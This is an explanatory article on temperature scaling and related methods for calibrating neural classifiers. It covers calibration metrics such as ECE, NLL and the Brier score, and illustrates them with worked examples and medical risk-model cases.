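# Temperature scaling for calibrating neural classifiers, with fixed and input-dependent temperatures

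## What confidence and calibration mean, and why decisions depend on them

Temperature scaling is a method for correcting the probabilities that a trained neural classifier attaches to its predictions. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "benign" or "malignant" for a tumour. People and other software often act on these probabilities. If they are systematically too high or too low, they lead to bad decisions even when the classifier is fairly accurate. Temperature scaling adjusts the probabilities with a single number, the temperature, and leaves the network unchanged.

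The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score for each class. These scores, called logits, can be any real numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, about 0.67 in this example.

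The softmax guarantees positive numbers that add up to one, but it does not guarantee that answers with confidence 0.67 are right 67% of the time. Checking that takes labelled data that the network has not learned from, so practitioners divide their data into three sets. They train the network on the training set, fit any later correction (such as a temperature) on the calibration set, and use the test set only to measure the result. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, split the 60,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into 50,000 for training, 5,000 for calibration and 5,000 for testing. They warn against fitting the correction on the training set, because a network's outputs are distributed differently on examples it has learned from than on new ones.

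Recommendations differ on how separate the calibration set must be from the data used to develop the model. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, who named temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), allow developers to calibrate on the same held-out set they use to choose training settings. In *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), Harris, Bench and colleagues, writing about medical sensor signals, ask for a set that was not used for training or model selection.

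### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

The calibration condition applies to groups of predictions. Whether a single prediction with confidence 0.8 is right or wrong, the outcome doesn't show that 0.8 was the wrong number. Guo and colleagues point out that no finite sample can verify the condition exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few predictions share precisely the same value. Every practical measure of calibration is therefore an approximation.

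The formula covers only the predicted class. Stricter definitions also require the probabilities of all the other classes to match their frequencies. These can matter in practice. For example, Harris and colleagues note that a doctor may want to know how likely the second or third diagnosis is. But the version for the predicted class is by far the most common in work on classifiers with many classes, according to *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024).

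Calibration is distinct from accuracy, the share of predictions that are right. A classifier that is right 60% of the time, always with confidence 0.6, is perfectly calibrated. If a classifier is right 95% of the time but always has confidence 0.99, it is much more accurate but miscalibrated. It is overconfident, as Guo and colleagues found modern networks typically are.

Calibration is also different from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For confidence, this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In medicine, the AUROC usually compares patients with and without a disease. In both cases it depends only on the order of the numbers. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues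 (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even women at extremely high risk would appear safe. The real model also underestimated risk, though less severely. Among 894 women it ranked tumours well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied.

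### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose a person can review any prediction at a cost of 1 and will catch every error, while a missed error costs 10. If a prediction has probability $p$ of being right, leaving it unreviewed costs $10(1-p)$ on average. Reviewing it has the lower expected cost when $10(1-p) > 1$, or $p < 0.9$.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.95, but only 80 are correct. Nobody reviews them because 0.95 is above the 0.9 threshold. The 20 errors cost 200, while reviewing all 100 predictions would have cost 100. Underconfidence also wastes money, though less at these prices. If the confidence is 0.80 but 95 of the 100 predictions are correct, people review them all at a cost of 100, when reviewing none would have cost 50.

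Miscalibration harms a threshold decision only when it puts the confidence and the true accuracy on opposite sides of the threshold. A classifier with confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.95 is miscalibrated, but skipping review is still the right decision if the threshold is below 0.95. Near the threshold, the harm can be serious. Van Calster and colleagues note that a miscalibrated medical model can lead to worse decisions than treating everyone, or no one, without a model.

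US guidelines, for example, base advice on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, partly on a patient's predicted risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. Under the 2018 guideline, doctors calculated that risk with formulas called the Pooled Cohort Equations. These overestimated present-day risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026). At a treatment threshold of 7.5%, a 50% overestimate is enough to move a patient with a true risk of 5% into the group advised to consider a statin.

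In March 2026 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association replaced the equations with newer ones, called PREVENT. According to the summary of the new guideline in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), PREVENT ranks patients about as well as the old equations but is much better calibrated, with risk estimates that tend to be 40% to 50% lower. Because the estimates were lower, the treatment thresholds had to change too. Spitz and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which projected that about 14.3 million fewer adults would qualify for statins if PREVENT were used with the old 7.5% threshold. The 2026 guideline lowered the threshold to 5% and added other grounds for treatment, and Spitz and colleagues estimate that eligibility among adults aged 30 to 79 rises from 39.8% to 54.3% under the new guideline.

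ADNEX and the heart equations are not neural networks, but the same thing happens with networks. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammogram-reading system at 12 screening sites in London without letting it influence care. Its AUROC was 0.98, the same as on older data. But the team had used mammograms from 2016 to choose the score above which the system recalls a woman for further tests. With that cut-off, in 2023 the system recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had to reset the cut-off after about two weeks.

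For one fixed decision, users can tune a cut-off on fresh data instead of calibrating the model. This works less well when users weigh errors differently. Surgeons using ADNEX often choose a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer properly treated, but clinicians from different countries considered anything from 5% to 40% reasonable. With calibrated probabilities, each clinician can apply their own threshold without having to tune a separate cut-off.

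### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

The reliability diagram is the standard way to show calibration. An analyst sorts the test predictions into bins by confidence (0.0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), computes the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin, and plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated classifier gives points close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The basic diagram does not show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may come from only a few predictions. Vasilev and D'yakonov suggest adding each bin's share of the predictions to the plot.

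Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In this formula $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. A case with 100 predictions in two bins is small enough to work by hand:

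| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, so confidence differs from accuracy by eight percentage points on average. The diagram would also show that the classifier is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one, which the ECE leaves out because it adds the gaps without regard to their direction.

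### Where ECE misleads

The value of ECE depends on the bins. If the analyst merges the two bins above, the result is one bin with average confidence 0.78 and accuracy 0.74, and the ECE falls from 0.08 to 0.04. The classifier has not changed at all. Some of its overconfidence has cancelled against its underconfidence, a risk of binning that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also describes. (Narrower bins do not remove every kind of cancellation, since different groups of inputs can have opposite errors at the same confidence.)

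Narrow bins give noisy estimates because each holds few predictions. If a bin holds ten predictions from a perfectly calibrated classifier, all at confidence 0.8, the most likely result is eight correct answers, but seven or nine would be unremarkable. The average gap between accuracy and confidence in such a bin is about 0.10, and it shrinks to about 0.01 with 1,000 predictions. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance gaps don't cancel out. As *V-ECE* (2026) notes, the binned estimate is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. Bins of equal width make the problem worse because most confidences tend to lie near the top of the scale, so a few bins hold nearly all the predictions and the others are almost empty.

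How much the choice of bins matters depends on the data. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the language model GPT-5.2 gave for its answers to the multiple-choice test MMLU. Most of the values were 90, 95 or 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge could move a large block of answers, and the ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 bins and 20. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), which studied classifiers that label every pixel of an image, found that going from 20 bins to 50 barely changed the ECE of most calibration methods and did not change their ranking. That comparison did not include very coarse bins, and the large number of pixels probably helped. A small difference in ECE between two methods is less reliable when it is measured on only a few thousand examples.

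Better estimators exist, including ones that smooth over confidence instead of dividing it into bins. But according to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator can reliably recover the squared-gap version of ECE from finite data without assumptions about the problem.

Even with unlimited data, ECE would have a more basic weakness, which is that it doesn't measure how well confidence separates safe predictions from doubtful ones. Imagine a classifier that is right 85% of the time, and replace its confidence on every input with 0.85. Its predictions stay the same and its ECE is zero, because its confidence always equals its overall accuracy. With the review costs above, people review every prediction whose confidence is below 0.9, so they review everything, at a cost of 100 per 100 cases. Now compare a classifier with the same accuracy and also an ECE of zero, but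 whose confidence is 0.98 on half the inputs and 0.72 on the other half. People review only the less confident half, which costs 50, and the one error expected among the remaining cases costs 10, for a total of 60.

Chidambaram and Ge tried this trick on a real network, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They estimated its average accuracy on 10,000 calibration images, used that one number as the confidence for every prediction, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the other classes. Then they compared the result with ordinary temperature scaling on 40,000 test images:

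| Version | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

The useless method easily wins if methods are judged only by accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge observe that many influential papers on calibration reported little beyond those two measures. They do not dispute the papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but a reader who sees only accuracy and ECE cannot rule out that a method improved its score by discarding information.

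### Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score

The last two columns of the table expose the trick. Negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called cross-entropy or log loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

where $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability given to the true class $y_i$ of example $i$. A probability of 0.8 for the true class adds 0.22 to the sum, 0.1 adds 2.30 and 0.01 adds 4.61. A probability of zero makes the NLL infinite, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

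The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, averaged over the examples:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_{i,k} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. No single example can contribute more than 2, so the Brier score is less sensitive to an occasional very bad prediction. Lower is better for both measures, and neither needs bins.

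NLL and the Brier score are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Suppose there are two classes and the first has a true chance of 0.8. Predicting 0.8 gives an expected NLL of 0.50 and an expected Brier score of 0.32. Predicting 0.95 exaggerates the chance and gives worse scores of 0.64 and 0.365. A classifier also scores worse if it gives every input the same confidence than if it is suitably more confident on the inputs where it is more often right.

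The price of this is that the scores measure more than calibration. A formula in *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) makes the mixture visible for events with two outcomes. If a fraction $w_k$ of the predictions have probability $q_k$, and the event happens in a fraction $a_k$ of those cases, then

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (q_k - a_k)^2 + \sum_k w_k\, a_k(1 - a_k)$$

This version counts only the event, so its values are half those of the formula that sums over both classes. The first sum is calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when the event's frequency in each group is near 0 or 1, which means the classifier separates cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't.

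If the event is "the prediction is correct" and all predictions in a bin share the same confidence, the earlier example of 100 predictions in two bins has a calibration term of 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007 and a refinement term of 0.187, which gives a Brier score of 0.194. A constant confidence of 0.74, the overall accuracy, has no calibration error and a refinement term of 0.192, so it scores slightly better. The original confidences carried a little information about which answers were right, but their miscalibration raised the score by more than that information lowered it. Correcting the confidences to 0.80 and 0.65 lowers the score to 0.187, which is better than the constant's. Under a proper score, a constant confidence can therefore do better than informative but miscalibrated confidences, but losing information always makes the refinement term worse.

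Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that the same kind of split holds for strictly proper scores in general, with any finite number of classes, so it applies to NLL too. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, used the split to re-examine histogram binning, which replaces each class probability with the frequency observed among calibration examples with similar values. Resin averaged the results over seven networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. When the new probabilities were not forced to add up to one, the calibration part of the Brier score fell from 0.039 to 0.003, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the total Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865.

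A network can have a lower NLL than its predecessor because it is better at telling classes apart, even if its calibration is no better or somewhat worse. Chidambaram and Ge therefore recommend reporting NLL or the Brier score alongside a measure of calibration error, rather than instead of it.

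## How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, the temperature $T$, and then applies the softmax as usual:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a classifier gives an input the logits 4, 2 and 1. At $T = 1$ the formula is the ordinary softmax, and the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. At $T = 2$ the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140. The predicted class is the same, but its confidence is lower.

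| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.320 | 0.289 |

A temperature of $T$ raises the ratio between any two class probabilities to the power $1/T$. At $T = 1$, class 1 is $e^{4-2} = 7.39$ times as likely as class 2. At $T = 2$, it is $e^{(4-2)/2} = 2.72$ times as likely, and 2.72 is the square root of 7.39. A ratio above 1 stays above 1, so the classes keep their order. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and so does a list of the five most likely classes.

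As $T$ grows without limit, every ratio approaches 1 and every class approaches the probability $1/K$. As $T$ shrinks towards zero, the ratios grow without limit and the class with the highest logit takes all the probability. (If several classes tie for the highest logit, they share it equally.)

Temperature scaling also works without the logits, for example when the owner of a model releases only its probabilities. The logarithm of a softmax probability equals the logit minus a constant that is the same for every class, so the constant cancels when the softmax divides by the sum. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) explains that it is enough to raise each probability to the power $1/T$ and divide by the new total. For $T = 2$, the square roots of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042 are 0.919, 0.338 and 0.205, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140 again. A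 computer may round a tiny probability to zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the software that accompanies *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) replaces any log-probability below about −90 with that value.

The word "temperature" comes from statistical physics. In thermal equilibrium, the probability that a physical system is in a given state has the same form as a temperature-scaled softmax probability, with the state's negative energy in place of the logit. Heating the system spreads the probability over more states.

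### From Cox's test to neural networks

Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea behind temperature scaling to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 wanted to test whether a set of probabilities for yes-or-no events was calibrated. Cox's test uses the observed outcomes to estimate a multiplier, the inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$. If the probabilities are calibrated, the multiplier should be 1. An estimate above 1 indicates that the probabilities vary in the right pattern but too little, and an estimate between 0 and 1 indicates that they vary too much. Medical researchers still use versions of this test to check risk models.

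In 1999 John Platt used a similar formula to correct a classifier's output. Platt worked with support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary and score each input by its distance from that boundary. A distance isn't a probability, so Platt scaling converts the score $z$ into one:

$$q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Platt scaling fits $a$ and $b$ by minimising the NLL. With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference between the two logits. If $z$ is that difference, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

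Suppose a network trained on unbalanced data gives the positive class too much probability on every input. A negative $b$ can correct this, but temperature scaling, which leaves out $b$, can't, because it always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged. The advantage of leaving out $b$ is that predictions stay the same, whereas including it can change them. For example, with $a = 1$, setting $b = -1$ lowers the probability for a score of 0.5 from 0.62 to 0.38, which flips the predicted class.

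Guo and colleagues extended Platt scaling to many classes in 2017, and temperature scaling was the simplest of their extensions. Physicists already used the formula, and machine learning researchers used it in distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one), but Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use for calibration. The method is now an option in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning.

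### Fitting the temperature

Fitting takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network once on each example in the calibration set, and store the logits and the true label.
2. For a candidate value of $\beta$, multiply the stored logits by $\beta$, apply the softmax and compute the NLL.
3. Search for the $\beta$ with the lowest NLL.
4. Divide the logits of every new input by $T = 1/\beta$.

The quantity to minimise is

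$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(\beta z_{i,k}) - \beta z_{i,y_i}\right]$$

where $z_{i,k}$ is the logit of class $k$ for example $i$, and $y_i$ is the true class.

For example, a calibration set might contain 100 examples with two classes. For 50 of them, the logits differ by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.982, and 45 of the predictions are right. For the other 50, the logits differ by 1, which gives a confidence of 0.731, and 35 are right. The classifier is overconfident in both groups, and its NLL is 0.516 at $T = 1$. The NLL falls to its minimum of 0.472 at $T = 1.69$, then rises to 0.504 at $T = 3$.

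The search takes very little computation because the network runs only once per example. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations of a standard solver, which took a fraction of a second. They reported that even a naive search over candidate temperatures was faster than any other calibration method they tried.

The search is easy because $L(\beta)$ is convex. Its slope is

$$L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{i,k}(\beta)\, z_{i,k} - z_{i,y_i}\right]$$

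where $p_{i,k}(\beta)$ is the scaled probability of class $k$ for example $i$. The first term in the brackets is the expected logit, meaning the average logit if one drew the class at random from the scaled probabilities. The second is the logit of the class that was actually true. Differentiating again gives the variance of the logit under the same random draw, averaged over the examples. A variance can't be negative, so the slope never decreases as $\beta$ grows, and a solver can't get stuck in a false minimum. (The minimum is strictly unique unless the logits tie on every example, or the set contains no errors, a case discussed below.) It lies at a positive $\beta$ as long as the true class has a higher logit, on average, than a class picked at random, which is true of any useful classifier.

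Searching over $\beta = 1/T$ is better than searching over $T$. Both give the same best temperature, but the NLL is not convex in $T$ because it flattens out towards $\log K$ as $T$ grows.

### What holds at the best temperature

At the minimum the slope is zero, so the average logit of the true class equals the average expected logit. Statisticians call this kind of condition moment matching. Mattei and Loureiro rewrite it in a form that is easier to interpret, using entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

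$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. It is also the expected NLL if labels are drawn from the classifier's own probabilities. At the best temperature, the NLL on the calibration set equals the average entropy of the scaled probabilities. In the example with 100 predictions, both are 0.472.

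Comparing the average entropy with the NLL before scaling shows whether the temperature has to rise or fall. In the example, the average entropy at $T = 1$ is 0.336 and the NLL is 0.516. The classifier does worse than its own probabilities imply, so the temperature must rise above 1.

Moment matching does not guarantee that average confidence equals accuracy. In the example, the scaled confidences are 0.914 and 0.644, which average 0.779, but 80% of the predictions are right. This happens because the condition weights each example by the gap between its logits, so the group with a gap of 4 counts four times as much as the other group. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative by Clarté and colleagues, expectation consistency, which chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy. In the example this is $T = 1.48$, with confidences of 0.937 and 0.663. Neither temperature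 produces confidences that match the true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.70, since a single temperature can't fit both groups. Expectation consistency performs about as well as minimising NLL, and Clarté and colleagues showed that it can do better on synthetic problems.

NLL is still the usual choice, partly because it is a proper score. As the calibration set grows, the fitted temperature approaches the one that brings the predicted probabilities as close to the true ones as a single temperature can. Most networks already minimise NLL during training, so it may not be obvious why minimising it again on the calibration set would help.

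The usual explanation is overfitting. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training NLL by becoming more confident. Guo and colleagues observed this in a network trained on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its test NLL got worse even as its test error fell from 29% to 27%. The temperature is fitted to examples the network was not trained on, and a single parameter is unlikely to overfit them. Mattei and Loureiro caution that overfitting may not be the full explanation, because theoretical work on simpler models shows that calibration does not steadily worsen as models gain parameters.

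### When the calibration set contains no errors

The fit fails if the classifier gets every calibration example right. Raising $\beta$ then increases the probability of the true class on every example, so the NLL keeps falling and never reaches a minimum. The best temperature is effectively zero, and every future prediction gets a confidence of 1.

This would be correct if the classifier really never made mistakes. More often, the calibration set is too small. A classifier with 98% accuracy has about a 13% chance of making no errors on 100 examples, and a negligible chance on 1,000.

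Even when there are some errors, the temperature can depend heavily on just a few of them. Take 100 examples with two classes, where the logits always differ by 3 and the confidence is always 0.953:

| Errors among 100 examples | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 |

Mattei and Loureiro give two remedies. The first is to require $T \geq 1$, so that scaling can never make the classifier more confident. This is safe, but it prevents scaling from correcting a classifier that really is underconfident. The second is Laplace smoothing, which in general adds a small amount of imaginary data so that no outcome gets zero probability. Berta and colleagues use a form of it in their software for this case.

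### Entropy and the closest distribution

A higher temperature is supposed to make a classifier less certain, and for a single input it always does. For the logits 4, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.107 at $T = 0.5$, 0.524 at $T = 1$, 0.906 at $T = 2$ and 1.091 at $T = 10$, close to the maximum of $\log 3 = 1.099$. Mattei and Loureiro give a short proof that entropy never falls as temperature rises, based on the formula

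$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(z)$ is again the variance of the logit under a random draw from the scaled probabilities. The right-hand side is never positive, so entropy falls or stays level as $\beta$ rises.

Raising the temperature lowers the confidence, the total probability of the top two classes, the total of the top three, and so on. In the example, the top two classes total 0.958 at $T = 1$ and 0.860 at $T = 2$. Mathematicians call this relation between distributions majorisation, and it implies that most reasonable measures of spread, not only entropy, increase with temperature. The result dates back to 1965.

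Raising the temperature $T$ makes the class probabilities for each input more even, but it can make their averages over many inputs less even. Suppose a two-class classifier favours class A on one input by a logit gap of 4 and class B on another by a gap of 0.5. At $T = 0.1$, both predictions have probabilities above 99%, so the average probability of each class is about 50%. At $T = 1$, the probability of A on the first input is still 98%, but the probability of B on the second is only 62%, and the averages become 68% for A and 32% for B. This matters to anyone who uses the average probabilities to estimate how common each class is.

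Another result concerns how much temperature scaling disturbs the original probabilities. Suppose someone decides that the probabilities $p$ for an input should have a particular entropy. Many distributions have that entropy, and one could choose the distribution $q$ closest to $p$, measuring distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

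If $p$ has a single most likely class and gives every class some probability, the closest distribution to $p$ with a given entropy is a temperature-scaled version of $p$. For instance, Mattei and Loureiro start with the probabilities 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 and set the target entropy to 0.9. An inverse temperature of about 0.37, or $T \approx 2.7$, reaches this target and gives probabilities of about 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62.

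Guo and colleagues proved that temperature scaling gives the highest total entropy over the calibration set of any way of assigning probabilities that satisfies the moment-matching condition. It therefore adds no certainty beyond what the condition requires.

These results support treating temperature scaling as a natural, minimal correction, but they don't show that it gives the right probabilities. The first result takes the target entropy as given, so it doesn't determine how uncertain the classifier should be about a particular input. It also depends on the choice of divergence, and other measures of distance generally lead to other corrections.

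### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

Temperature scaling treats all classes alike. Three well-known extensions relax this by replacing the single multiplier with a larger set of numbers, which practitioners also fit by minimising NLL on the calibration set:

| Method | Input to the softmax | Numbers to fit | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $z/T$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
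| Vector scaling | $v_k z_k + b_k$ for each class | $2K$ | 20 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | $Wz + b$ | $K^2 + K$ | 110 | 1,001,000 |
| Dirichlet calibration | $W \log p + b$ | $K^2 + K$ | 110 | 1,001,000 |

Vector scaling gives each class $k$ its own multiplier $v_k$ and offset $b_k$, so it can correct a classifier that overrates some classes and underrates others. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, found this problem in a network trained on CIFAR-10. After temperature scaling, the network's confidence in its predicted class was close to calibrated, but its probabilities for individual classes were still systematically wrong, with errors in opposite directions for two of the ten classes.

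Matrix scaling also lets the logit of one class affect the probability of another. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the matrix $W$ determines how much the logit of class $j$ adds to the score of class $i$, so the matrix can correct confusions between particular classes. Kull and colleagues tested this kind of matrix in their own method, Dirichlet calibration, on a network that classifies digits in house numbers. One entry raised the probability of "2" whenever the network gave a high probability to "8", and the network then confused the two digits 26 fewer times.

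Dirichlet calibration applies its matrix to the log-probabilities instead of the logits. Kull and colleagues derived it by assuming that, for each true class, the classifier's probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of numbers that add up to one. Bayes' rule gives the formula in the table from this assumption, although the method can work even when the assumption is false. Temperature scaling is the special case in which $b$ is zero and $W$ has $1/T$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

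Temperature scaling gives the same result with logits or log-probabilities, but the choice matters when the scaling uses a full matrix. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 produce the same probabilities as logits of 14, 12 and 11. Dirichlet calibration, which uses log-probabilities, must treat these two inputs identically, while matrix scaling, which uses logits, can treat them differently. If the overall level of the logits is related to how reliable a prediction is, only matrix scaling can use that information.

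More flexible methods overfit more easily. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), matrix scaling amounts to adding another fully connected layer to the network, and the calibration set is usually small. With 1,000 classes and 25,000 calibration images, matrix scaling has about 40 parameters per image. Researchers therefore add penalties that keep the extra parameters small unless the data clearly support them. Kull and colleagues penalise the offsets and the off-diagonal entries of the matrix. Berta and colleagues first fit an ordinary temperature and then penalise every departure from it. The penalties are stronger when there are fewer calibration examples, so with little data their method stays close to temperature scaling.

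All three extensions can change the predicted class. If vector scaling doubles the second logit and leaves the first alone, logits of 3 and 2 become 3 and 4, and the prediction changes from the first class to the second. Mattei and Loureiro proved that if $Wz + b$ has the same top class as $z$ for every possible set of logits, then the resulting probabilities are exactly those of temperature scaling.

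The proof uses ties. If all the logits are zero, every class ties for first place, and they must still tie after the correction, so all the offsets in $b$ must be equal. Inputs where only two or three classes tie for first place then show that, within each column of $W$, all the entries off the diagonal must be equal. This shared value adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax output, so the correction reduces to multiplying all the logits by a single positive number.

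The theorem requires the top class to stay the same for every possible input, but a fitted matrix might change few or no predictions on real data. A changed prediction can also be an improvement, as it was for the house numbers. Mattei and Loureiro recommend temperature scaling for very accurate classifiers, because changed predictions could lower their accuracy more than raise it. Getting more flexibility without changing any predictions requires a nonlinear correction. A temperature that varies by input is one option, because dividing an input's logits by any positive number doesn't change its top class.

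A linear correction may also have the wrong shape. Berta and colleagues analyse a simple classifier, logistic regression, on two classes whose features follow normal distributions with different variances. Even there, the exact correction contains the square of the logit:

$$P(\text{class 1} \mid z) = \sigma(az^2 + bz + c)$$

For example, suppose the two classes are equally common. In class 0 the logits have mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and in class 1 they have mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The classifier gives an input with a logit of −4 only a 2% probability of belonging to class 1. But the true probability is 66%, because class 1's logits are spread out enough to fall near −4 more often than class 0's do. No temperature can correct this, because the correction would have to reverse the prediction, which temperature scaling never does. If the two variances are equal, the squared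 term disappears and Platt scaling is enough. Because the ideal correction can so easily be nonlinear, Mattei and Loureiro regard it as an open question why temperature scaling works as well as it does.

### Ranking and review

People often use confidence to decide which predictions to check. If they review a fixed share of cases, such as the least confident 10%, only the ranking by confidence matters. With two classes, a global temperature $T$ can't change that ranking, because the confidence is $\sigma(g/T)$, where $g$ is the gap between the higher and lower logits, and it rises with $g$ at every temperature. The same cases therefore go to review before and after scaling, and the AUROC for separating right predictions from wrong ones stays the same.

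Temperature does matter if people review every prediction below a fixed confidence, such as the 0.9 in the earlier example. To reach that confidence, a prediction needs a logit gap of 2.20 at $T = 1$ and 4.39 at $T = 2$. Raising the temperature therefore sends more cases to review, but their ranking by confidence stays the same.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) examined whether temperature scaling helps to choose which parts of a medical image a person should check. A network labelled each pixel in photographs of the retina as blood vessel or background. Maganti measured uncertainty in two ways. One was to repeat each prediction 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and the other was to repeat it on six flipped or rotated versions of the image. The more the repeated predictions disagreed about a pixel, the sooner that pixel went to review.

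| Source of uncertainty | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC for finding errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the network switched off | 1.20 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.722 |
| Flipped and rotated images | 1.35 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.881 |

Temperature scaling did not improve Maganti's review process, and it made calibration slightly worse. AUROC did not change, but this is weak evidence about confidence, because the review scores came from disagreement between predictions, which the temperature did not affect. The temperature could affect only one of the three review rules, the one that combined disagreement with confidence, and its effect there was small.

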